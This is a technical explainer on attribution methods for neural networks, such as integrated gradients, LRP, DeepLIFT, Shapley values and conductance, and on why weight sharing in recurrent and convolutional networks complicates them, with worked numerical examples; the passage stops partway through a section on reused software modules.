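# Attributing Predictions to Inputs in Recurrent and Convolutional Neural Networks: Why Feedforward Methods Do Not Transfer Directly

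## What input contributions are and how they are computed in a feedforward network

Input-contribution attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the encoded words of a sentence, into an output, such as a score for the class "horse". An attribution method gives each number in the list a share of that score, which is positive if the input raised the score and negative if it lowered it. In the literature, the terms "contribution", "relevance" and "importance score" have much the same meaning.

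Developers use these shares to check what a model relies on. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. A map of the contributing pixels can expose this kind of fault, which tends not to show up in accuracy figures.

The best-known attribution methods appeared between 2015 and 2017, and their rules suit feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds them up with a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $f$:

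$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad a = f(z)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and convolutional networks, which apply one small filter across an image, also contain operations that do not fit this pattern.

### Contribution, sensitivity and average importance

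Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction $F(x)$ as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ relative to a reference input $x'$, called a baseline. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline is a concrete input that represents the cause's absence. It is often a black image for an image classifier and an all-zero word vector for a text model.

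A contribution differs from a sensitivity, which is the derivative of the output with respect to an input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. This reverses the ranking, but both rankings are correct because the derivatives measure the effect of an extra dollar and the contributions measure how much of the total came from each investment.

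A contribution also differs from a variable's importance over a whole dataset. As Samek and colleagues point out, a feature may be present in two examples but matter to the prediction in only one, so it makes no sense to label the feature relevant in general. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give input $j$ the contribution $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $E[x_j]$ is the input's mean. Over the dataset, these contributions average to zero whatever the weight, because the positive and negative deviations cancel. A plain average can therefore hide an influential variable. Methods for dataset-wide attribution, such as the one in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), have to combine single-example scores in some other way.

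### Conservation

Most of the methods below aim at one accounting rule, conservation:

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and the DeepLIFT papers discussed below call it summation-to-delta. The property matters most when the size of the output is meaningful. If a model sets an insurance premium, for example, a customer can reasonably expect the itemised reasons to sum to the amount charged above the baseline.

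Conservation is a weak requirement by itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show this in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* with a rule that divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. For a sum with the terms 3 and −1 and no bias, the output is 2 and the rule yields contributions of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the output, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. The obvious answer, 3 and −1, also adds up to 2.

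For a layer of weighted sums, conservation comes almost for free. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between a quantity's actual and reference values. For neuron $j$ the bias is the same in both cases and drops out:

$$\Delta z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,\Delta x_i$$

Suppose that each unit of $\Delta z_j$ is worth $m_j$ to the final output. Input $i$ then earns $\Delta x_i \sum_j w_{ij} m_j$, summed over all the neurons it feeds. Adding this up over the inputs and changing the order of summation gives

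$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j w_{ij} m_j = \sum_j m_j \sum_i w_{ij}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_j\,\Delta z_j$$

which is exactly what the layer had to distribute. A nonlinearity with one input is no harder, since the whole change in its output can only go to that input. The accounting becomes a matter of choice where a unit combines several inputs by some operation other than addition, such as multiplying them or taking the largest.

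### Gradient×input and integrated gradients

The simplest method multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

$$a_i = x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient×input gives the right answer in the investment example. It implicitly takes zero as the reference and assumes that the slope at the actual input holds all the way back to zero. That assumption can fail badly in a nonlinear network. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input network $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with reference 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The derivative at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so gradient×input assigns the input a contribution of zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the reference.

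Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. Conservation holds in general because integrating a function's derivatives along a path gives the change in the function. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input instead of one.

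### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works through the network from back to front. Bach and colleagues set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output itself and then hand it down layer by layer, so that each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it. They present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. The most widely used for ordinary layers is the epsilon rule:

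$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, $z_j$ is the sum at the upper neuron including its bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. For the neuron with terms 3 and −1 and relevance 2, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives relevances of 3 and −1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they become 2.4 and −0.8, which sum to 1.6 because $\varepsilon$ absorbs the remaining 0.4. Biases also absorb some relevance, so LRP conserves relevance only approximately in practice, as Samek and colleagues acknowledge.

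Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that LRP without the stabiliser reduces to gradient×input in the common case where all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, and the denominators include the biases. LRP then fails where the function is flat, just as gradient×input does.

### DeepLIFT

The same group designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to avoid that failure. Later work mostly cites the version in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). The user picks a reference input and runs it through the network to get a reference activation for every neuron. DeepLIFT then passes back finite differences from those activations, instead of the derivatives that a gradient method would pass back.

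The central quantity is the multiplier. If $C_{\Delta x \Delta t}$ is the part of the change in a target neuron $t$ that the method attributes to the change in $x$, then

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier resembles a derivative measured over a finite step. Multipliers combine through a chain rule that has the same form as the one for derivatives. For inputs $x_i$, hidden neurons $y_j$ and target $t$:

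$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

If contributions add up correctly at each neuron, this rule makes them add up correctly over the whole network. This follows from swapping the order of the sums, as in the weighted-sum layer above. A single backward pass is enough to compute the contributions.

The multiplier depends on the kind of operation. The Linear rule applies to weighted sums, in both fully connected and convolutional layers, and in its basic form sets the multiplier equal to the weight. The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, and sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$, or to the derivative when $\Delta x$ is close to zero.

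Take the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation, the state in which more input no longer changes the output:

$$s = 1 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(s), \qquad y = 1 - r$$

At the reference input $(0, 0)$, $s = 1$, $r = 1$ and $y = 0$. At the input $(0.3, 0.5)$, the ReLU is active, with $s = r = 0.2$ and $y = 0.8$. Both derivatives of $y$ equal 1, so gradient×input gives contributions of 0.3 and 0.5. In DeepLIFT, the multiplier is −1 from each input to $s$, $-0.8/-0.8 = 1$ from $s$ to $r$, and −1 from $r$ to $y$. Their product is 1, so the contributions are again 0.3 and 0.5.

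At the input $(1, 1)$, the sum $s$ is −1, the ReLU returns zero, and $y = 1$. A small change in either input has no effect, so both derivatives are zero and gradient×input gives each input a contribution of 0, even though the output rose from 0 to 1. Removing one input at a time also gives 0 for each, because the other input keeps the output at 1. In DeepLIFT, $\Delta s = -2$ and $\Delta r = -1$, so the multiplier across the ReLU is 0.5. The product along the chain is $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$, so each input contributes 0.5 and the two contributions add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives the same contributions, since the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second.

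Gradient×input is also problematic just above a ReLU's threshold. A ReLU with a bias of −10 switches on when its input passes 10. At an input of $10 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small and positive, the output is only $\delta$, but gradient×input assigns a contribution of $10 + \delta$ to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT with a zero reference assigns $\delta$ to the input and nothing to the bias.

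Ancona and colleagues expressed these methods in a compact common form. In an ordinary network, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes at its nonlinearities. Replacing the slope at each nonlinearity with another factor gives a different attribution method.

| Method | Factor at a nonlinearity $f$ with input $z$ | Final multiplication by |
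|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | $f'(z)$, with the resulting gradient averaged along the path | $x_i - x'_i$ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $\big(f(z) - f(z')\big)/(z - z')$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

The LRP factor, $f(z)/z$, is a problem for sigmoids, which recurrent networks rely on heavily. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so the factor grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues observed that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps on sigmoid networks and suspected this was why. Tanh avoids the problem because it passes through the origin.

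DeepLIFT and LRP share another drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should receive identical attributions, even if they are implemented differently. Gradients meet this condition, but the finite differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use generally do not, because the chain rule for derivatives does not apply to them. A DeepLIFT score can therefore depend on how the function is implemented. In practice, though, DeepLIFT came very close to integrated gradients on most of the networks that Ancona and colleagues tested, and it was faster.

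### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players. For attribution the players are the inputs. One switches them from their reference values to their actual values one after another, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. With $N$ the set of $n$ inputs and $F(S)$ the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values:

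$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among all methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per input, a class that includes LRP and DeepLIFT, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. First, the terms must add up to the output. Second, a missing input must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that an input's marginal effect stays the same or grows in every combination of the other inputs, that input's score must not fall.

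Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the network's output for every subset of inputs, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to the Shapley value, though the approximation can be loose. In the example network, the input $(2, 1)$ again gives an output of 1. Both methods satisfy conservation, but the Rescale rule divides the output into 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 because either input alone would bring the output to 1.

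Attribution methods disagree about a function that returns the minimum of two inputs. With reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, the output is 1. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule attribute all of it to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues regard attributing everything to one input as misleading, because the output would have been zero if either input had been zero, and they devised the RevealCancel rule to avoid this.

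RevealCancel separates the positive and negative parts of the change entering a nonlinearity and averages each part's effect with and without the other. The minimum is $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so in this case the ReLU receives $+1$ from the first input and $-3$ from the second. Adding the positive part alone raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it after the negative part changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the negative part. After subtracting the ReLU's output from $x_1$, each input contributes 0.5.

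No independent measurement could settle which split is right. The equal split seems more justified for identifying which inputs the output needed, and the one-sided split for identifying which input determined its value.

### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and convolutional layers

A recurrent network reads a sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, for instance the words of a sentence, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. In its simplest form:

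$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias $b$ are the same at every step. The network may produce an output at each step or only after the last step, from $h_T$.

Unrolling turns this loop into a chain with one copy of the cell for each time step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the result as essentially a feedforward network in which the same parameters recur at every step. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works on recurrent networks by unrolling them this way. Any attribution rule for weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities can therefore also be applied to the simple recurrent network above.

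Practitioners more often use the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a second carried vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates. In the form that Samek and colleagues give, with the hidden state written as $h_t$ and tanh as the signal nonlinearity:

$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
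$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The vector $z_t$ is the candidate information from the current step. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the cell state, the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network. In each of the three products, one factor is a gate and the other is a signal. A gate scales its signal much as a weight would, but a weight is constant after training, while a gate depends on the current input and the previous hidden state. A word can therefore influence the output both through the information it supplies and through its effect on the gates.

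A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small windows. In one dimension, with a filter of $K$ weights and a step size, or stride, of $q$:

$$y_p = f\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, x_{pq+k}\Big)$$

The same weights apply at every position $p$. Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise a window with one number. Average pooling takes the mean, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Max pooling takes the largest value and discards the others. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) treats both convolutional and unrolled recurrent networks as feedforward networks with shared weights. For attribution, the similarity is limited because an LSTM multiplies activations together and a standard convolutional layer does not.

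### What the DeepLIFT paper left open

Shrikumar and colleagues end their 2017 paper with three open questions: how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, how to compute a good reference from the data, and how to pass importance through max operations other than by using the gradient.

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" already showed DeepLIFT working on convolutional networks. In the first experiment, a network with two convolutional layers was trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 99.2% accuracy. Each attribution method was then used to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose erasure should turn one digit into another. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the scores furthest. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, which suggests that saturation is rare on this dataset. In the second experiment, short patterns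 were planted in simulated DNA sequences 200 letters long, and a network was trained to detect when two of them, the binding patterns of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1, occurred together. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed the TAL1 pattern, and using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. One easy image dataset and one simulation are modest evidence, but they show that convolution itself did not prevent the method from working.

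Neither network used max pooling. The digit network used strides instead, and the DNA network used average pooling. The 2016 preprint had run DeepLIFT on two networks with max pooling. For those layers, Shrikumar and colleagues wrote a rule that assigns the whole change to the largest input. Contributions still add up to the total change under this rule, so the question for convolutional networks is how to divide credit well at one type of layer, max pooling.

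According to the 2017 paper, DeepLIFT should be especially useful in recurrent networks, where sigmoid and tanh units often saturate, but the paper reported no experiment on one. The preprint had included a rule for products, which the 2017 paper dropped from its list of rules. When Ancona and colleagues applied the Rescale version to an LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews, its results differed from those of integrated gradients. They also showed that it violates conservation wherever a network multiplies signals. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) still listed specialised architectures and the choice of reference among the key challenges in applying DeepLIFT. As late as June 2026, *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* introduced its own definition of relevance inside an LSTM cell.

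## Weight sharing: what it breaks and what it leaves intact

Recurrent and convolutional networks differ most visibly from ordinary feedforward networks in reusing weights across time steps or positions, but this reuse does not by itself disrupt input contributions. It does break methods that read importance directly from the weights, leave a shared weight or filter with no single obvious contribution of its own, and cause some attribution software to fail when a network calls the same component twice.

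### Reading importance from the weights

Users of small networks often ranked input variables by the size of the weights attached to them. Take a network with one hidden layer, where $w_{ih}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $h$ and $v_h$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. Garson's algorithm, which G. D. Garson described in 1991, gives input $i$ the score

$$G_i = \frac{\sum_h \dfrac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}\,|v_h|}{\sum_j \sum_h \dfrac{|w_{jh}|}{\sum_k |w_{kh}|}\,|v_h|}$$

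The formula divides each hidden neuron's output weight among the inputs in proportion to their incoming weights, and its denominator scales the scores to sum to 1. Because the formula uses absolute values, a score cannot show whether a variable raises or lowers the output. According to *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, a manual page for the R package NeuralNetTools, the algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

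The connection-weight method keeps the signs:

$$C_i = \sum_h w_{ih}\,v_h$$

The connection weights method extends to several hidden layers by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* warns against comparing scores between models, because only the scores' signs and relative sizes within one model are meaningful.

The signs of the weights can change the result completely. Suppose that one hidden neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$, another computes $x_1$, and the output is the first minus the second. The output equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect on it. But Garson's algorithm gives $x_1$ a score of 0.75 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25. The connection-weight method gives them 0 and 1.

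Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested such methods on simulated data, where the true importance of each variable was known. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used field data, where it was not. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst. The result is strong evidence against Garson's algorithm but somewhat weaker evidence for connection weights, because the same three researchers developed that method, according to NeuralNetTools.

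Neither formula contains the input values, so the scores are the same for every example. This may be acceptable when each input always represents the same variable, such as water temperature. But a recurrent network that processes sentences applies the same weight matrix to every word. The matrix entries correspond to components of a word vector, so scores computed from them are the same for the third word and the tenth. Unrolling the network gives each word its own path to the output, but the product of the weights along that path depends only on the word's distance from the end.

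The same thing happens when a network slides the filter $(-1, 1)$ over three inputs and adds the two results. If each position counts as a hidden neuron, Garson's algorithm gives the inputs scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The middle input scores double only because two windows cover it. The connection weights are −1, 0 and 1, and on a longer input, every value except the two at the ends gets a connection weight of 0. Whenever a network sums a filter's results over all positions, the interior inputs all receive the same score, so a map of these scores cannot show where in an image the network detected a feature.

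### A recurrent weight used twice

The attribution methods of the previous section follow the values of a particular example through the network, so they have no difficulty with repeated weights. A linear recurrence is enough to show this:

$$h_t = u\,h_{t-1} + v\,x_t, \qquad u = 0.5,\quad v = 2,\quad h_0 = 0$$

For the inputs $x = (4, 1, 3)$, the state is 8 after the first step, $0.5 \cdot 8 + 2 \cdot 1 = 6$ after the second and $0.5 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 3 = 9$ after the third. Writing the output in terms of the inputs gives

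$$h_3 = u^2 v\,x_1 + u v\,x_2 + v\,x_3 = 2 + 1 + 6 = 9$$

The contributions of the three inputs are 2, 1 and 6. Gradient×input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give these numbers with a zero reference, because the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weight on $x_1$ contains $u$ twice, but a feedforward network with two separate weights of 0.5 would give the same contributions.

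The contribution of $u$ is harder to determine. It multiplies 0 at step 1, 8 at step 2, and 6 at step 3. Setting $u$ to zero in the last two uses has the following effects.

| Uses of $u$ set to zero | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Step 2 only | 7 | 2 |
| Step 3 only | 6 | 3 |
| Both steps | 6 | 3 |

The losses from removing each use of $u$ separately add up to 5, but removing $u$ altogether gives a loss of only 3. The path from $x_1$ runs through both uses, so blocking either one removes its contribution of 2, and the sum includes that contribution twice.

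Other methods do not give a single answer. The derivative of the output with respect to $u$ is 10, and multiplying it by the weight's value, 0.5, gives 5. Integrated gradients from $u = 0$ gives 3, the amount by which removing the weight lowers the output. A Shapley calculation that treats the two uses of the weight as players assigns 1 to the use at step 2 and 2 to the use at step 3. To measure the effect of deleting the weight, 3 is the right number, while the derivative is relevant for a small adjustment. Describing the role of $u$ at a particular step requires a separate number for each step.

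The choice of reference also matters, since zero is not an obviously neutral value for a weight. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) interpolates between two checkpoints of a model, which are copies of its weights saved at different times, and uses the older copy as the reference. If an earlier version of the recurrence had $u = 0.4$, its output would have been 8.08, so the change in $u$ would account for 0.92 of the current output. This quantity is well defined, but it describes the effect of training between the checkpoints, not the weight's total contribution.

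Some recent work on language models attributes predictions to weights and inputs together. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends LRP so that the relevance of a matrix product equals the combined relevance of its inputs, weights and biases. This preserves the total, but relevance assigned to the weights is no longer available to the inputs, so the input scores are not comparable with those of ordinary LRP. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into components and computes their contributions separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). Language models apply the same matrices at every token, so this method measures each use of a shared weight separately. It avoids double counting as long as nobody adds the separate effects afterwards.

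### A filter used at two positions

Take the filter $(-1, 1)$ again and apply it to the inputs $(3, 4, 6)$. A ReLU follows at each position, and the network adds up the results:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-3 + 4) = 1, \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-4 + 6) = 2, \qquad F = y_1 + y_2 = 3$$

Both ReLUs are active, so the first input contributes −3 and the last contributes +6. The middle input contributes +4 at the first position and −4 at the second, for a total of 0. The three contributions add up to 3, as conservation requires. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference give the same total for each input.

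A contribution of 0 normally suggests that the network did not use the input, but here it used the input twice. Setting the middle value to zero confirms that it affects the output, which rises from 3 to 6. The first window becomes −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the second becomes 6. Shapley values, which take such combinations of inputs into account, give the three inputs −1.5, 0.5 and 4. Integrated gradients correctly sums the middle input's contributions to 0, so an analyst has to look at the two positions separately to see whether the network used it.

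The uses of the filter as a whole are easier to account for than the uses of $u$ in the recurrence. Removing the filter at the first position lowers the output by 1, removing it at the second lowers it by 2, and removing it at both lowers it by 3. The effects add up because the applications of a filter within one layer don't feed into one another, unlike those of a recurrent weight, and because the next operation in this network is an addition. They can fail to add up when a later layer combines them nonlinearly, but that would happen even without weight sharing.

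The contribution of an individual weight inside the filter is again ambiguous. The weight 1 multiplies the values 4 and 6, which suggests a contribution of 10. But removing it makes the sums for both windows negative, so the ReLUs return zero and the output falls by only 3.

### Crediting a filter or channel

Because of this, researchers usually credit a whole filter rather than its individual weights. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the filter's score is a sum over the neurons in that channel.

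Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derived such a score from integrated gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the neurons $y$ of any hidden layer that separates the two. Keeping only the term for one neuron gives that neuron's conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

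The integral runs along the same path as in integrated gradients. The conductances of all neurons in the layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the example above, the neurons at the two positions have conductances of 1 and 2, and the filter's conductance is 3.

The formula looks expensive, because it seems to need the derivative of every hidden neuron with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over the inputs is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the path, so

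$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the hidden neurons follow as the input moves away from the reference. Ordinary gradient code can calculate it. The same paper reports strong results for DeepLIFT on hidden neurons with less computation, but without the theoretical guarantees.

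Dhamdhere and colleagues checked conductance on Inception, an image classifier in which they examined 5,484 filters. For 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time. The resulting drop in the score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with the filters' activations and 0.92 with gradient×activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute gradient×activation's higher correlation to the test, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a derivative. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the test cannot show conductance to be better than gradient×activation.

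Two further experiments favour conductance more clearly. In the first, removing filters cumulatively in order of conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence, an earlier measure that averages gradients without multiplying by the change in the neuron, changed the predicted class for only five images. In the second experiment, a simple classifier took as inputs a few filters ranked highest by each measure. With five filters per measure, accuracy averaged over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient×activation. With 20 filters, it was 88% and 84%.

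Conductance also worked on a convolutional network with 256 filters that classified the sentiment of reviews. Its correlation with the effect of removing filters was 0.88. Internal influence had a correlation of −0.43 because it leaves out the sign and size of the change in the input. Most filters consistently pushed the classification towards either positive or negative, and three responded to "not good" and to similar wording in other sentences.

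A filter's total score, summed over all positions, does not show where in the image the filter mattered. Suppose a filter responds equally strongly on the left and right of an image, and a later layer counts the left response as evidence for a class and the right response as evidence against it. If the two contributions are +5 and −5, the filter's score is 0, the same as for a filter that never responds. A score of 10 could come from one position that contributes 10 or from a hundred positions that contribute 0.1 each.

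Concept relevance propagation retains the location. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, run the usual backward pass of LRP but let relevance through only one chosen channel $c$ of a layer. Relevance passes from the neuron at position $(p, q)$ of channel $j$ to a lower neuron $i$ by the rule

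$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)} = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}}\;\delta_{jc}\;R_{(p,q,j)}$$

where $z_{i(p,q,j)}$ is the part of the sum $z_{(p,q,j)}$ that comes from neuron $i$, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the others. The result is a separate map of the input for each channel. In an image of a dog, one map may show where a channel that responds to fur found evidence and another where a channel for eyes did. Adding up a map gives the channel's total relevance, and adding up only the values in one region gives its relevance there.

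In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues asked participants whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. Participants who saw the channel maps and example images for each channel recognised an influence in 89% of the cases where there was one and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. Participants who saw integrated gradients scored close to 50% on both measures, the level expected from guessing, but were the most confident. The example images may have helped as much as splitting relevance by channel, so the study does not isolate the benefit of the split. The method also assumes, for simplicity, that each channel represents one concept.

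Both kinds of score are still used. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies concept relevance propagation to a convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. It sums relevance over positions to get one number per filter, and computes a map for the filter to show which bases were involved.

### Whether attributions move with the input

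Weight sharing gives convolutional networks a symmetry. When an object moves, the filter outputs move with it, and if the network then averages over all positions, its prediction stays the same. Such a network is called invariant to shifts. Its explanations should respect the symmetry by being equivariant, meaning that the attribution map shifts along with the input. To test this, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, shift the input in every permitted way and compare each new map with the original map shifted by the same amount. Their score is the average cosine similarity across these comparisons, with 1 indicating perfect equivariance.

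Gradients pass this test for a simple reason. Let $P$ be the matrix that shifts the input by moving its values to new positions. If $F(Px) = F(x)$ for every $x$, differentiating both sides gives $P^\top \nabla F(Px) = \nabla F(x)$. The inverse of such a matrix is its transpose, so

$$\nabla F(Px) = P\,\nabla F(x)$$

When the input shifts, its gradient shifts by the same amount, and so does gradient×input. Integrated gradients does too if the shift leaves the reference unchanged, because every point on the path then shifts in the same way. An all-zero image is unchanged by a shift, but a photograph or a random sequence generally is not.

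An unsuitable reference can prevent contributions from shifting with the input, even for a shift-invariant function such as the sum of three inputs. With the reference $(1, 0, 0)$, the input $(0, 4, 0)$ has contributions of −1, 4 and 0. Shifting the input to $(0, 0, 4)$ should change them to 0, −1 and 4, but the actual contributions are −1, 0 and 4 because the reference has not shifted. The cosine similarity between the expected and actual contributions is 16/17, or about 0.94.

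Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the test on networks that classified heartbeats and images of clothing. They used cyclic shifts, in which values that leave one end re-enter at the other. This made the networks exactly invariant, so any score below 1 was a defect of the explanation. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, which draw their references at random, failed. The methods that kept their reference unchanged under these shifts behaved as the derivation predicts.

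They then replaced the final averaging over positions with a layer that has separate weights for each position, a common design. Training on randomly shifted examples kept the predictions almost invariant, but the equivariance of the attribution maps dropped considerably. Two functions can have nearly the same values and very different derivatives, so approximate invariance of the output guarantees little about the gradients. The explanations are less clearly at fault here, because a network with separate weights for each position may use different evidence after a shift, and an accurate map would have to reflect that. The equivariance score is a clean test of an attribution method only when the network is exactly invariant, which strides and the treatment of image borders often prevent.

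Recurrent networks share weights over time but do not have this symmetry. In the linear recurrence above, the sequence $(4, 0, 0)$ gives an output of 2 and $(0, 4, 0)$ gives 4. The same value contributes twice as much when it arrives one step later, and an attribution method should reflect that difference.

### Reused modules and built-in recurrent layers

Weight sharing also causes a practical problem in attribution software. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch build networks from modules, objects that hold a layer's weights and the function it computes. Integrated gradients needs only the gradient of the whole network, which PyTorch calculates correctly however often a module runs. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with its own multiplier, so it needs the actual and reference values at that point.

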